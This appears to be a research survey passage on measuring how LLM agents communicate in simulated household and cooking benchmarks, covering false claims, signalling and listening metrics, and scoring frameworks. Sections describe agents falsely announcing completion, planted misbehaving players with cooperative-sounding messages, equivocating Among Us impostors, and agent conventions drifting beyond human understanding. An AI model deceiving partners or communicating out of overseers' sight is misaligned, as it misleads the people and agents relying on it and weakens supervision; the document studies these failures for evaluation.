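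Agents can also coordinate without addressing each other. In another experiment, *MECoBench* replaced messages with a shared record in which each agent wrote what it had seen, what it planned to do and which object it had claimed. With this record, the Qwen3-VL models succeeded more often in the parallel tasks than with broadcast and used far fewer tokens, but they did worse in the sequential tasks. A note that Alice has claimed the plate is enough for Bob to choose something else, but a handover also requires the two to be at the same door at the same time.

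The shared record partly pools the agents' observations, since every agent can read what the others write. Sending every worker's camera images to a leader pools them further. Adding these images raised the success rate of Gemma 4 31B but lowered that of Qwen3-VL 32B, probably because Qwen3-VL, the weaker model, could not make good use of so many images. The pooled controller in TDW-MAT also had more information than separate agents and did not benefit from it.

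### What the agents tell each other

*MECoBench* also used keywords to sort the agents' messages by type. The table shows how often each type appeared and the difference in success rate between episodes with and without it.

| Type of message | Parallel, frequency | Parallel, difference in success | Sequential, frequency | Sequential, difference in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a plan | 75.6% | +4.6 points | 86.3% | +16.9 points |
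| Requests a specific action | 57.1% | +12.2 | 54.3% | +13.1 |
| Gives own location | 47.3% | +9.1 | 68.0% | +7.6 |
| Reports an object | 25.9% | +5.0 | 16.3% | −6.7 |
| Asks about a partner's state or location | 17.6% | −10.1 | 48.5% | −15.5 |
| Corrects a mistake | 16.9% | −6.7 | 6.9% | −11.3 |
| Assigns a room or subtask | 15.7% | +1.9 | 8.5% | −11.5 |

*MECoBench* infers that specific requests, such as asking a partner to grab the second apple in the kitchen, are easier to act on than a general division of the home. This is plausible, but the table can't establish it because the episodes come from many models and team sizes. If stronger models make more specific requests and also succeed more often, the same difference would appear even if the requests had no effect.

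Agents succeeded less often in episodes where they asked about each other, but those episodes also involved more objects, and agents in them more often reported being stuck or unable to find something. They probably asked because they were already having difficulty.

Agents usually correct each other after one has picked up the wrong object, so episodes with corrections start at a disadvantage. Among parallel episodes with at least one such error, those with corrections had a success rate 5.1 points lower than those without. When *MECoBench* compared parallel episodes with equal numbers of errors, those with corrections had a success rate 2.4 points higher. In the sequential tasks, the same adjustment raised the advantage of episodes with corrections from 5.8 points to 11.8. *MECoBench* did not make this adjustment for other types of message.

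Messages can also spread mistakes. In 1% of parallel and 1.5% of sequential episodes, an agent falsely announced that the task was complete, and none of these episodes succeeded. In one example, an agent reported that everything was on the bathroom counter, and the whole team waited until time ran out. The agents' prompts included the current state of progress, which was enough information to reject the claim.

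In another episode, an agent mistook a bowl for a wine glass and announced that it had the glass. Two other agents believed it and turned to the remaining objects, so nobody fetched the real glass. Without the message, they would have kept looking for it.

### Why the two tests disagree

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found no significant drop in performance when agents couldn't send messages, while *MECoBench* found a drop for every model it tested. The two tests differ in what an agent gives up to send a message, whether the tasks need two agents, and how old the models are.

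The results probably differ partly because a message takes a step in C-WAH but not in *MECoBench*. In Seo and colleagues' C-WAH runs with GPT-4o mini, two CoELA agents sent about ten messages in 60 steps. If they shared the talking equally, each gave up about five steps, so their messages had to save that much time before the team gained anything. In *MECoBench*, any step a message saves is a net gain. If messages took a step there, an agent with 30 steps that spoke before every action would have only 15 left for the chore.

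Quick messages alone don't guarantee a large benefit. Messages take almost no simulated time in TDW-MAT, yet two CoELA agents delivered only 2 percentage points more of the target objects than one CoELA agent paired with a planner. A firmer answer would require running the same agents on the same tasks while varying how long messages take.

The best-supported explanation is whether a task needs two agents, because *MECoBench* varied this while keeping the chores, the models and the free messages the same. Confining the agents to separate rooms more than doubled the average loss in performance from not talking. In C-WAH, either agent can do every part of the chore, so an agent that hears nothing can carry on. The need for two agents can't be the whole explanation, because silent pairs also did worse in the parallel tasks.

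The evidence about newer models is weak. No model was run in both tests, and the models in *MECoBench* show no clear trend. In the parallel tasks, Qwen3.5 9B had the highest success rate with messages, and its rate fell the least without them, though a pair that succeeds so often may not need messages much. Other findings suggest that a model's ability matters. GPT-3.5 sent more useless messages than GPT-4 when it controlled CoELA, and in the October 2026 experiments on PARTNR, the stronger models made better use of information about their partner's activity. Running GPT-4 on *MECoBench*, or a current model on C-WAH with and without messages, would test this directly.

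Test size and step limits also matter. A test of ten C-WAH episodes could miss a 10% benefit, while *MECoBench* has 96 chores in each version. *MECoBench* also has a tight step limit, so a few wasted steps can turn a success into a failure, whereas a C-WAH agent that wastes ten steps still has plenty of time to finish.

The comparison in *MECoBench* also leaves out one of the main reasons to talk. Its agents normally know where the objects are, so they have few discoveries to share. Without the locations, talking pairs using GPT-5-mini succeeded in only 34% of the parallel tasks, down from 92%, even though they had 80 steps instead of 60. A second agent raised the success rate by only 2 percentage points. *MECoBench* reports no silent runs under these conditions, where a message about an empty cabinet should help most.

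## What the scores do not show about coordination through language

The benchmarks count steps, deliveries and successes, and *MECoBench* adds failed handovers, conflicting actions and tokens. None of these scores depends directly on whether a message was true, was understood by the partner or changed what anyone did. A message can slow a team down or save it from a mistaken plan, as Seo and colleagues point out, and the final score combines both effects.

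### Whether a message is true

Suppose Bob writes, "The wine glass is on the bedroom shelf." The simulator tracks every object at every step, so a program could check whether his sentence is true as soon as he sends it.

If the sentence is false, Bob's observations help explain why. He may have seen the glass on the shelf before Alice moved it, so his report is out of date. He may never have seen a glass and guessed. Or he may have just seen it in the kitchen and either misspoken or lied. A sentence can also be true when Bob sends it and false by the time Alice acts on it. A full check would therefore need the state of the house at both moments and a record of what Bob had seen.

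*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults, points out that a message can be readable and still contain incomplete, outdated or corrupted information. *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for teams of language-model agents, sorts 61 communication failures by type. Of these, 23 were outdated or redundant messages, nine were factual errors and seven were premature announcements that the task was finished. The largest group includes repeated questions, so not all of its messages are false statements.

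*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, by Vardhan Dongre and Dilek Hakkani-Tür, comes closest to checking whether agents' messages in a simulated home are true. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür added text messages to PARTNR, recorded what each agent had seen, and sorted the objects named in messages by who had seen them.

| Who had seen the object | When a message costs a step | When messages are free |
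|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 110 (22%) | 95 (25%) |
| Sender only | 59 (12%) | 31 (8%) |
| Receiver only | 5 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither | 337 (66%) | 245 (65%) |

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe the last group as hallucinated or forecast. A mention in this group is not necessarily a hallucination, because an agent that plans to look for a toy pineapple may name it before either agent has seen it. An agent can also name an object that both have seen but give the wrong room. The table therefore shows whether the sender could have known about an object from its own observations, but this alone does not establish whether the message was true.

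They also measured how far the two agents' knowledge of the house overlapped. Suppose Alice has seen a plate and a cup, and Bob has seen the cup and a glass. They have seen one of the three objects in common, so the overlap is 1/3. If Alice tells Bob about the plate, the overlap rises to 2/3. If she also mentions a spoon that neither has seen, it falls to 2/4, because the formula adds the spoon to Bob's list.

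When Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled both agents and each message used up a step, messages lowered the overlap by 0.15. When objects that neither agent had seen were left out of the calculation, messages raised the overlap by 0.19. The drop is partly due to the formula, which never adds the spoon to Alice's list, although she may believe in it as firmly as Bob does.

The agents also completed fewer tasks when they could talk. Sonnet's success rate was 70.6% without messages, 52.9% when each message used up a step and 41.2% when messages used no steps. Messages that used up a step also lowered success by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the unfounded references, but they tested no condition with those references removed, so the cause is unproven. The sample may be smaller than the 80 episodes they report, because all the published success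 rates for Sonnet are multiples of 1/51.

This result conflicts with *MECoBench*, where messages helped. One possible reason is that agents in *MECoBench* normally receive a list of possible object locations, so they have less need to guess.

### Signalling and listening

A true message is useless if it contains nothing relevant or the partner ignores it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three possible faults: the message format loses necessary information, the sender leaves out relevant evidence, or the recipient misuses what it receives. A team's final score doesn't show which of these faults occurred.

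Two older concepts help to do so. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, studied agents that develop their own signals through reinforcement learning. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if a message changes its behaviour:

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

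Here π(o, m) is the receiver's behaviour given observation o and message m, 0 is an empty message, and the bars denote the distance between the resulting courses of action.

One measure of signalling is speaker consistency, which compares the sender's message m with its own next action a:

speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The sum runs over all pairs of action and message. Suppose Bob fetches the plates half the time and the glasses the other half, and always correctly announces which. Each of the two pairs that occur has probability 0.5 and contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 bits, so the total is one bit. If he chose his announcement by tossing a coin, the total would be zero.

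This calculation does not involve Alice. To find out whether Bob's message changes what she does, a researcher could save the episode just before she reads "I have the plates", then run her planner many times from that point. In half the runs, the researcher would replace the message with an irrelevant sentence such as "The sofa is in the living room". Suppose Alice goes for the glasses in 90% of the runs with the real message and 50% of those with the irrelevant one. The real message has then raised the chance of a sensible division of work by 40 percentage points.

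Lowe and colleagues measure listening with the causal influence of communication, which applies the same formula to Bob's message and Alice's action while the researcher changes the message. The result in this example is about 0.15 bits. It would be zero if Alice chose the glasses equally often in both cases. For messages too varied to list, Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a sample.

Their experiment shows why both measures are needed. Pairs of agents played a simple game in which the payoffs changed every round and each agent could send a message without penalty before acting. In the smallest version, speaker consistency was 0.202, so the messages appeared informative. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents whose partners received random symbols in place of the real messages. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, although the messages could not have helped anyone.

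The correlation arose because the same layers of the network produced both the message and the action. When separate networks produced them, it fell to 0.028. Similarly, if one language model writes Bob's message and chooses his action, the two may agree even if Alice never reads the message.

Switching messages off is an imperfect test of whether agents use their partners' messages. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may perform worse without messages only because the missing input is unfamiliar. In *MECoBench*, each agent also writes its message before choosing an action, and the message becomes part of its own input, so writing may help the sender plan. Silencing the agents removes this possible benefit along with their partners' information. Replacing the messages each agent receives with ones from an unrelated episode, while leaving its own in place, would separate the two effects.

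Positive listening also includes changes for the worse. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand". *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses a stricter measure. An agent decides once before and once after it receives messages, and the measure counts how often a wrong decision becomes right. Researchers could do the same with a language-model planner by running it twice from a saved state, but they would also need to count right decisions that become wrong.

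A good sender tells its partner things the partner doesn't know. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür calculated what share of the objects a sender mentioned had been seen only by the sender, then subtracted the same share for all the objects the sender knew about. The result was −0.085 when sending a message used up a step and −0.232 when it did not, so agents tended to mention what their partner already knew. When messages did not use up a step, agents often repeated nearly identical status reports.

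### Noticing and repairing misunderstandings

Suppose Bob writes that the glass is on the kitchen table and Alice thinks he means the coffee table. She might ask him, check for herself, or search the wrong room until time runs out. A dialogue log contains evidence of the misunderstanding, but neither C-WAH nor TDW-MAT scores how the agents handle it.

Researchers could plant the error by changing one word of Bob's message before it reaches Alice. They would then record whether either agent notices, how many steps pass before Alice's record is correct, and how much longer the task takes than in an unaltered run. Planting errors would also avoid a problem in *MECoBench*, where corrections occur mostly in episodes that are already going badly.

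Agreement between agents does not prove understanding. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe agents that stopped too early because one had confirmed the other's claim. In one episode, both came to believe they had finished a task when they had completed none of it. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that a robot treat its predictions about a partner as hypotheses and confirm them by observation before acting. The same rule would suit reports that an agent can easily check.

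### Talking to strangers

Most of the C-WAH and TDW-MAT results come from two agents with the same model and the same instructions. Each agent may understand the other's messages partly because it would have written the same thing. Studies also reuse each other's instructions. Li and colleagues' C-WAH prompt for LIET contains the same two scripted promises as CoELA's and the same request for accurate, helpful and brief messages, so a LIET agent and a CoELA agent would begin with a common agreement about what to report.

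A better test would pair agents from different developers. Five agents make five pairs of identical agents and ten mixed pairs. If the mixed pairs do much worse than expected from how each member does with a copy of itself, the identical pairs have been relying on shared habits.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested mixed groups of four LLM agents in the Stag Hunt, a text game where each player chooses between a small, safe reward and a larger one that depends on the others' cooperation. The players were Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, or two pairs from the same model families.

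| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with one-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 100% |

The first column suggests that related models have an advantage even without communicating, so testing identical pairs would overstate how well a model cooperates. Exchanging even one word can remove most of that advantage, as the second column suggests. But these players only had to agree on one of two choices, which requires far less shared language than describing where a plate is, and they did not have to search a house.

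Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish each other. With the standard payoffs, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128, because other agents exploited and punished those that announced their cooperation. Household benchmarks give both agents the same goal, so they can't show this kind of harm.

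### Mistaken and dishonest partners

None of the studies of faulty and deceptive agents discussed here use Watch-and-Help, ThreeDWorld or Habitat. The most similar agent in the three benchmarks is the Watch-and-Help helper with a random goal, but it sends no messages.

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran an embodied test using the cooking game Overcooked, which they extended to four players. Each player had an assigned job, and the team had 180 seconds to serve as many soups as possible. GPT-5.4 mini controlled all four players. In most episodes, Player 2 received hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time, but its messages remained cooperative.

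Player 2 had three versions. The "Reneger" promised one thing and did another. The "Misallocator" did useful work that belonged to someone else. The "Disruptor" left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, which slowed everyone down later. The table gives averages over three kitchens, with 30 episodes in each.

| Player 2 | Soups served | Teammates named Player 2 | Named Player 2 and described the problem in one message |
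|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 7.4 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 97% | 31% |

The Disruptor did the most damage, although its teammates named it most often. They could see that tomato slices were missing, but the cause was several steps earlier. They often repeated a request such as "bring the tomato slice" without adding information. In nearly half of the corrections against the Reneger, a teammate said it would do the job itself.

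Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when a single message both names the player at fault and describes the problem. The evidence is a correlation, and the three kinds of misbehaviour also differ in how easy they are to work around. By design, criticism could not change Player 2's actions, so the experiment tests how the other players reorganise. It doesn't show whether talking to a mistaken partner can correct its behaviour.

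In another condition, the prompt told agents to identify and confront whoever was causing a breakdown. The average with the Disruptor rose from 2.7 soups to 4.8, but with four cooperative players it fell from 8.0 to 5.0. These averages differ from those in the table, perhaps because they come from only one of the kitchens. With only cooperative players, the agents began to treat ordinary delays as misconduct, and each accusation interrupted two players' work. A benchmark that tests suspicion only with dishonest partners would not detect this drop.

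Messages can also do harm when the sender is honestly mistaken. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied text tasks in which one agent passes its answer to another. When the second agent would have answered correctly alone, a wrong message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. Messages often helped when it would have been wrong alone, so an agent that ignored every message would lose that help.

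Checking statements against the simulator would catch only some deception, because a true statement can also mislead. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. The language-model impostors mostly equivocated and seldom lied outright, though this rarely helped them win. In a household task, Bob could truthfully tell Alice "I have looked around the bedroom" and still mislead her if he had opened none of the cabinets.

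C-WAH could include a dishonest partner without any new chores. Suppose Alice and Bob take 57 steps on average when Bob is honest and 70 when he is silent. If they take 85 when Bob works just as hard but sends false reports, believing him adds 15 steps compared with hearing nothing. Varying the share of false reports would show the point at which the pair becomes slower than if Bob were silent.

### Whether people can follow the conversation

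Messages between language-model agents are usually in English, but a person in the house might not be able to follow them. The LIET prompt labels objects with a name and a number, such as 712. The simulator gives both agents these numbers, so they know which plate a message refers to, but a person looking at four plates on a table would not know which one had that number.

Conventions may also drift as agents work together. LIET's agents revise a shared list of tips for writing messages, and their C-WAH score would not fall if they settled on abbreviations that only they understood. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports that agents that learn their own signals easily settle on non-verbal or degenerate strategies even when they appear to be communicating.

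The human trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues measured whether people liked working with an agent that addressed them. Researchers could test whether people can follow what agents tell each other by showing one group only the dialogue and asking what each agent will do next and where the missing objects are. A second group would see only the actions. Repeating the test after the same two agents had worked together for many episodes would show whether their language had drifted.

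Whether people can interpret the agents' messages matters for supervision as well as convenience. Lowe and colleagues give human monitoring, for example to find faults, as a reason to measure communication more closely. A person who can't interpret the messages would have to wait for a fault to appear in the agents' behaviour.

### Thinking time in COOP²

Neither simulator steps nor token counts measure the time a team spends waiting for a model's output. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) addresses this as part of a broader attempt to score the process of cooperation.

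COOP² uses two clocks. One counts actions in the simulated world, and the other measures the real time agents spend thinking and talking. At any moment an agent is reasoning, waiting for others, carrying out its plan or dealing with a message that interrupted it. The world advances only when every agent has a plan, so one slow agent delays the whole team. An episode ends when either clock runs out.

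The framework also states what each task demands of a group, using four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Agents act at the same time | Three agents push a block together |
| Spatial | Agents are in suitable places | All three stand on the same side of the block |
| Participation | Enough capable agents take part | Two agents collect the coal |
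| Dependency | Earlier steps are complete | Each agent already has the right tool |

Yang and colleagues applied these constraints to a block-pushing game, CUBE, and to MA-Crafter, a grid world in which agents gather resources and make tools. In MA-Crafter, one agent can collect wood, but iron requires three agents with stone pickaxes. Wood is worth one point, iron 25 and a diamond 80.

For each attempt, the score for a constraint is

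violation = 1 − min(s, 1)

where s measures how far the group satisfies it. If s is the share of the required agents that qualify, as the definitions suggest, three agents beside the iron with only two suitable pickaxes have a spatial violation of 0 and a dependency violation of 1/3. An ordinary score would record only that they got no iron.

The experiments compared agents that worked without messages, agents with a leader, and agents that spoke in a fixed order. The table gives averages over five runs of MA-Crafter for two of the six combinations of model and team size.

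| Team | Communication | Points | Steps completed | Messages | Spatial violation | Dependency violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | None | 809 | 100 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | Leader | 267 | 68 | 37 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Three GPT-5.4 agents | Fixed order | 182 | 54 | 27 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Six GPT-5.4 mini agents | None | 87 | 82 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Six GPT-5.4 mini agents | Leader | 142 | 63 | 127 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
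| Six GPT-5.4 mini agents | Fixed order | 27 | 23 | 75 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Talking left the GPT-5.4 teams with a third to nearly half fewer steps. They also earned fewer points per step, perhaps because the most valuable resources come last and a shorter episode leaves less time to reach them. A leader seemed to help the six weaker agents, but scores varied too much between runs for five runs to confirm this. The silent GPT-5.4 team's points, for example, had a standard deviation of 406.

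The GPT-5.4 teams that talked made fewer attempts without the necessary tools, a difference that appears in the violations but not in the points. Their conversations may therefore have improved their plans while using up the time needed to carry them out. With a faster model or a longer time limit, the same conversations might raise their scores.

Yang and colleagues also use the constraints to decide when agents should talk. Before the agents act, the repair method groups them by intended task and estimates whether their plans will satisfy each constraint. If three agents set out for iron and one lacks a stone pickaxe, the method opens a temporary channel for those three and shows them which constraint they are about to violate. They can then revise their plans or bring in another agent. The method waits before opening another channel for that task.

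In a run with three GPT-5.4 mini agents, the first repair came while the agents were still planning to collect basic resources. Afterwards they switched to making tools, then collected stone and later coal, and their score rose sharply near the end. Yang and colleagues report that the method improves success in both games and all three communication set-ups, but this run is the only detailed evidence. A fair test would need repeated runs with and without repair under the same time limit.

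### Scoring requests in Collab-Overcooked

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores individual contributions to a joint task. Two agents cook in separate halves of a kitchen and can exchange ingredients only across a shared counter. Only one knows the recipe, so neither can finish alone. Each of the 30 recipes comes with lists of correct actions for both agents.

The measures start from how closely an agent's actions match such a list:

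trajectory efficiency = (1 + β²)D / (m + β²n)

Here m is the number of actions on the list, n is the number of actions the agent took, D is the number of listed actions it took in the right order, and β = 0.95. If the list has six actions and the agent has taken eight, including the first five on the list in order, its score is 0.72. The score rises to 0.81 if the agent's next action is the missing sixth, and falls to 0.67 if that action is useless.

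A request counts as successful if the requested action would raise the partner's score, and a response counts as successful if the action taken raises that score. Initiating capability is the share of necessary requests that an agent gets right, and responding capability is the same measure for responses. Most of the larger models were better at responding than at initiating.

GPT-4o's success rate fell from 94% on the easiest recipes to 4% on the hardest, while ten human participants stayed close to perfect at every level. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed. Part of the problem was where an exchange came in the recipe. Four models usually handled the first exchange well and later ones badly, and when Sun and colleagues moved a difficult exchange to the beginning, performance improved markedly.

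This way of scoring suits recipes because a researcher can list every correct sequence of actions, whereas a household chore allows too many to list. The scoring also covers only requests for action, and both agents in *Collab-Overcooked* can see the state of the whole kitchen. In C-WAH, "The bedroom cabinets are empty" could be the most useful message of the episode, even though it contains no request and matches no listed action.

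### When the outcome is enough

For someone choosing between two finished systems, the quality of the conversation is largely irrelevant if a chore such as setting the table gets done. Success and speed may be all the buyer needs to know, provided the test counts thinking time and uses the same kinds of home, chore and partner that the system will encounter. Outcomes are also informative when a task can't succeed without communication, as in *Collab-Overcooked*, because poor messages then lower the score directly.

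An agent's score with one partner is weak evidence of how it will do with another. In Habitat 3.0, people compensated for a robot with a fixed habit, and a patient partner could likewise compensate for an agent that sends misleading messages. Agents that divide the work by chance can also match the score of agents that coordinate.

Outcome scores from small tests also miss rare failures. In *MECoBench*, for example, agents falsely announced completion in only about 1% of parallel episodes. At that rate, a ten-episode test like C-WAH has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure. Checking whether every message is true could give earlier warning by also catching false claims that happened to do no harm.

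But a developer who selects agents by process measures alone can choose the worse team. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's experiment, silent agents chose the same action on the same object in 94% of the moments when both were replanning. Costly messages cut this to 1.5%, but the success rate also fell by 18 points. The GPT-5.4 teams in COOP² likewise had fewer dependency violations when they talked, but earned far fewer points.
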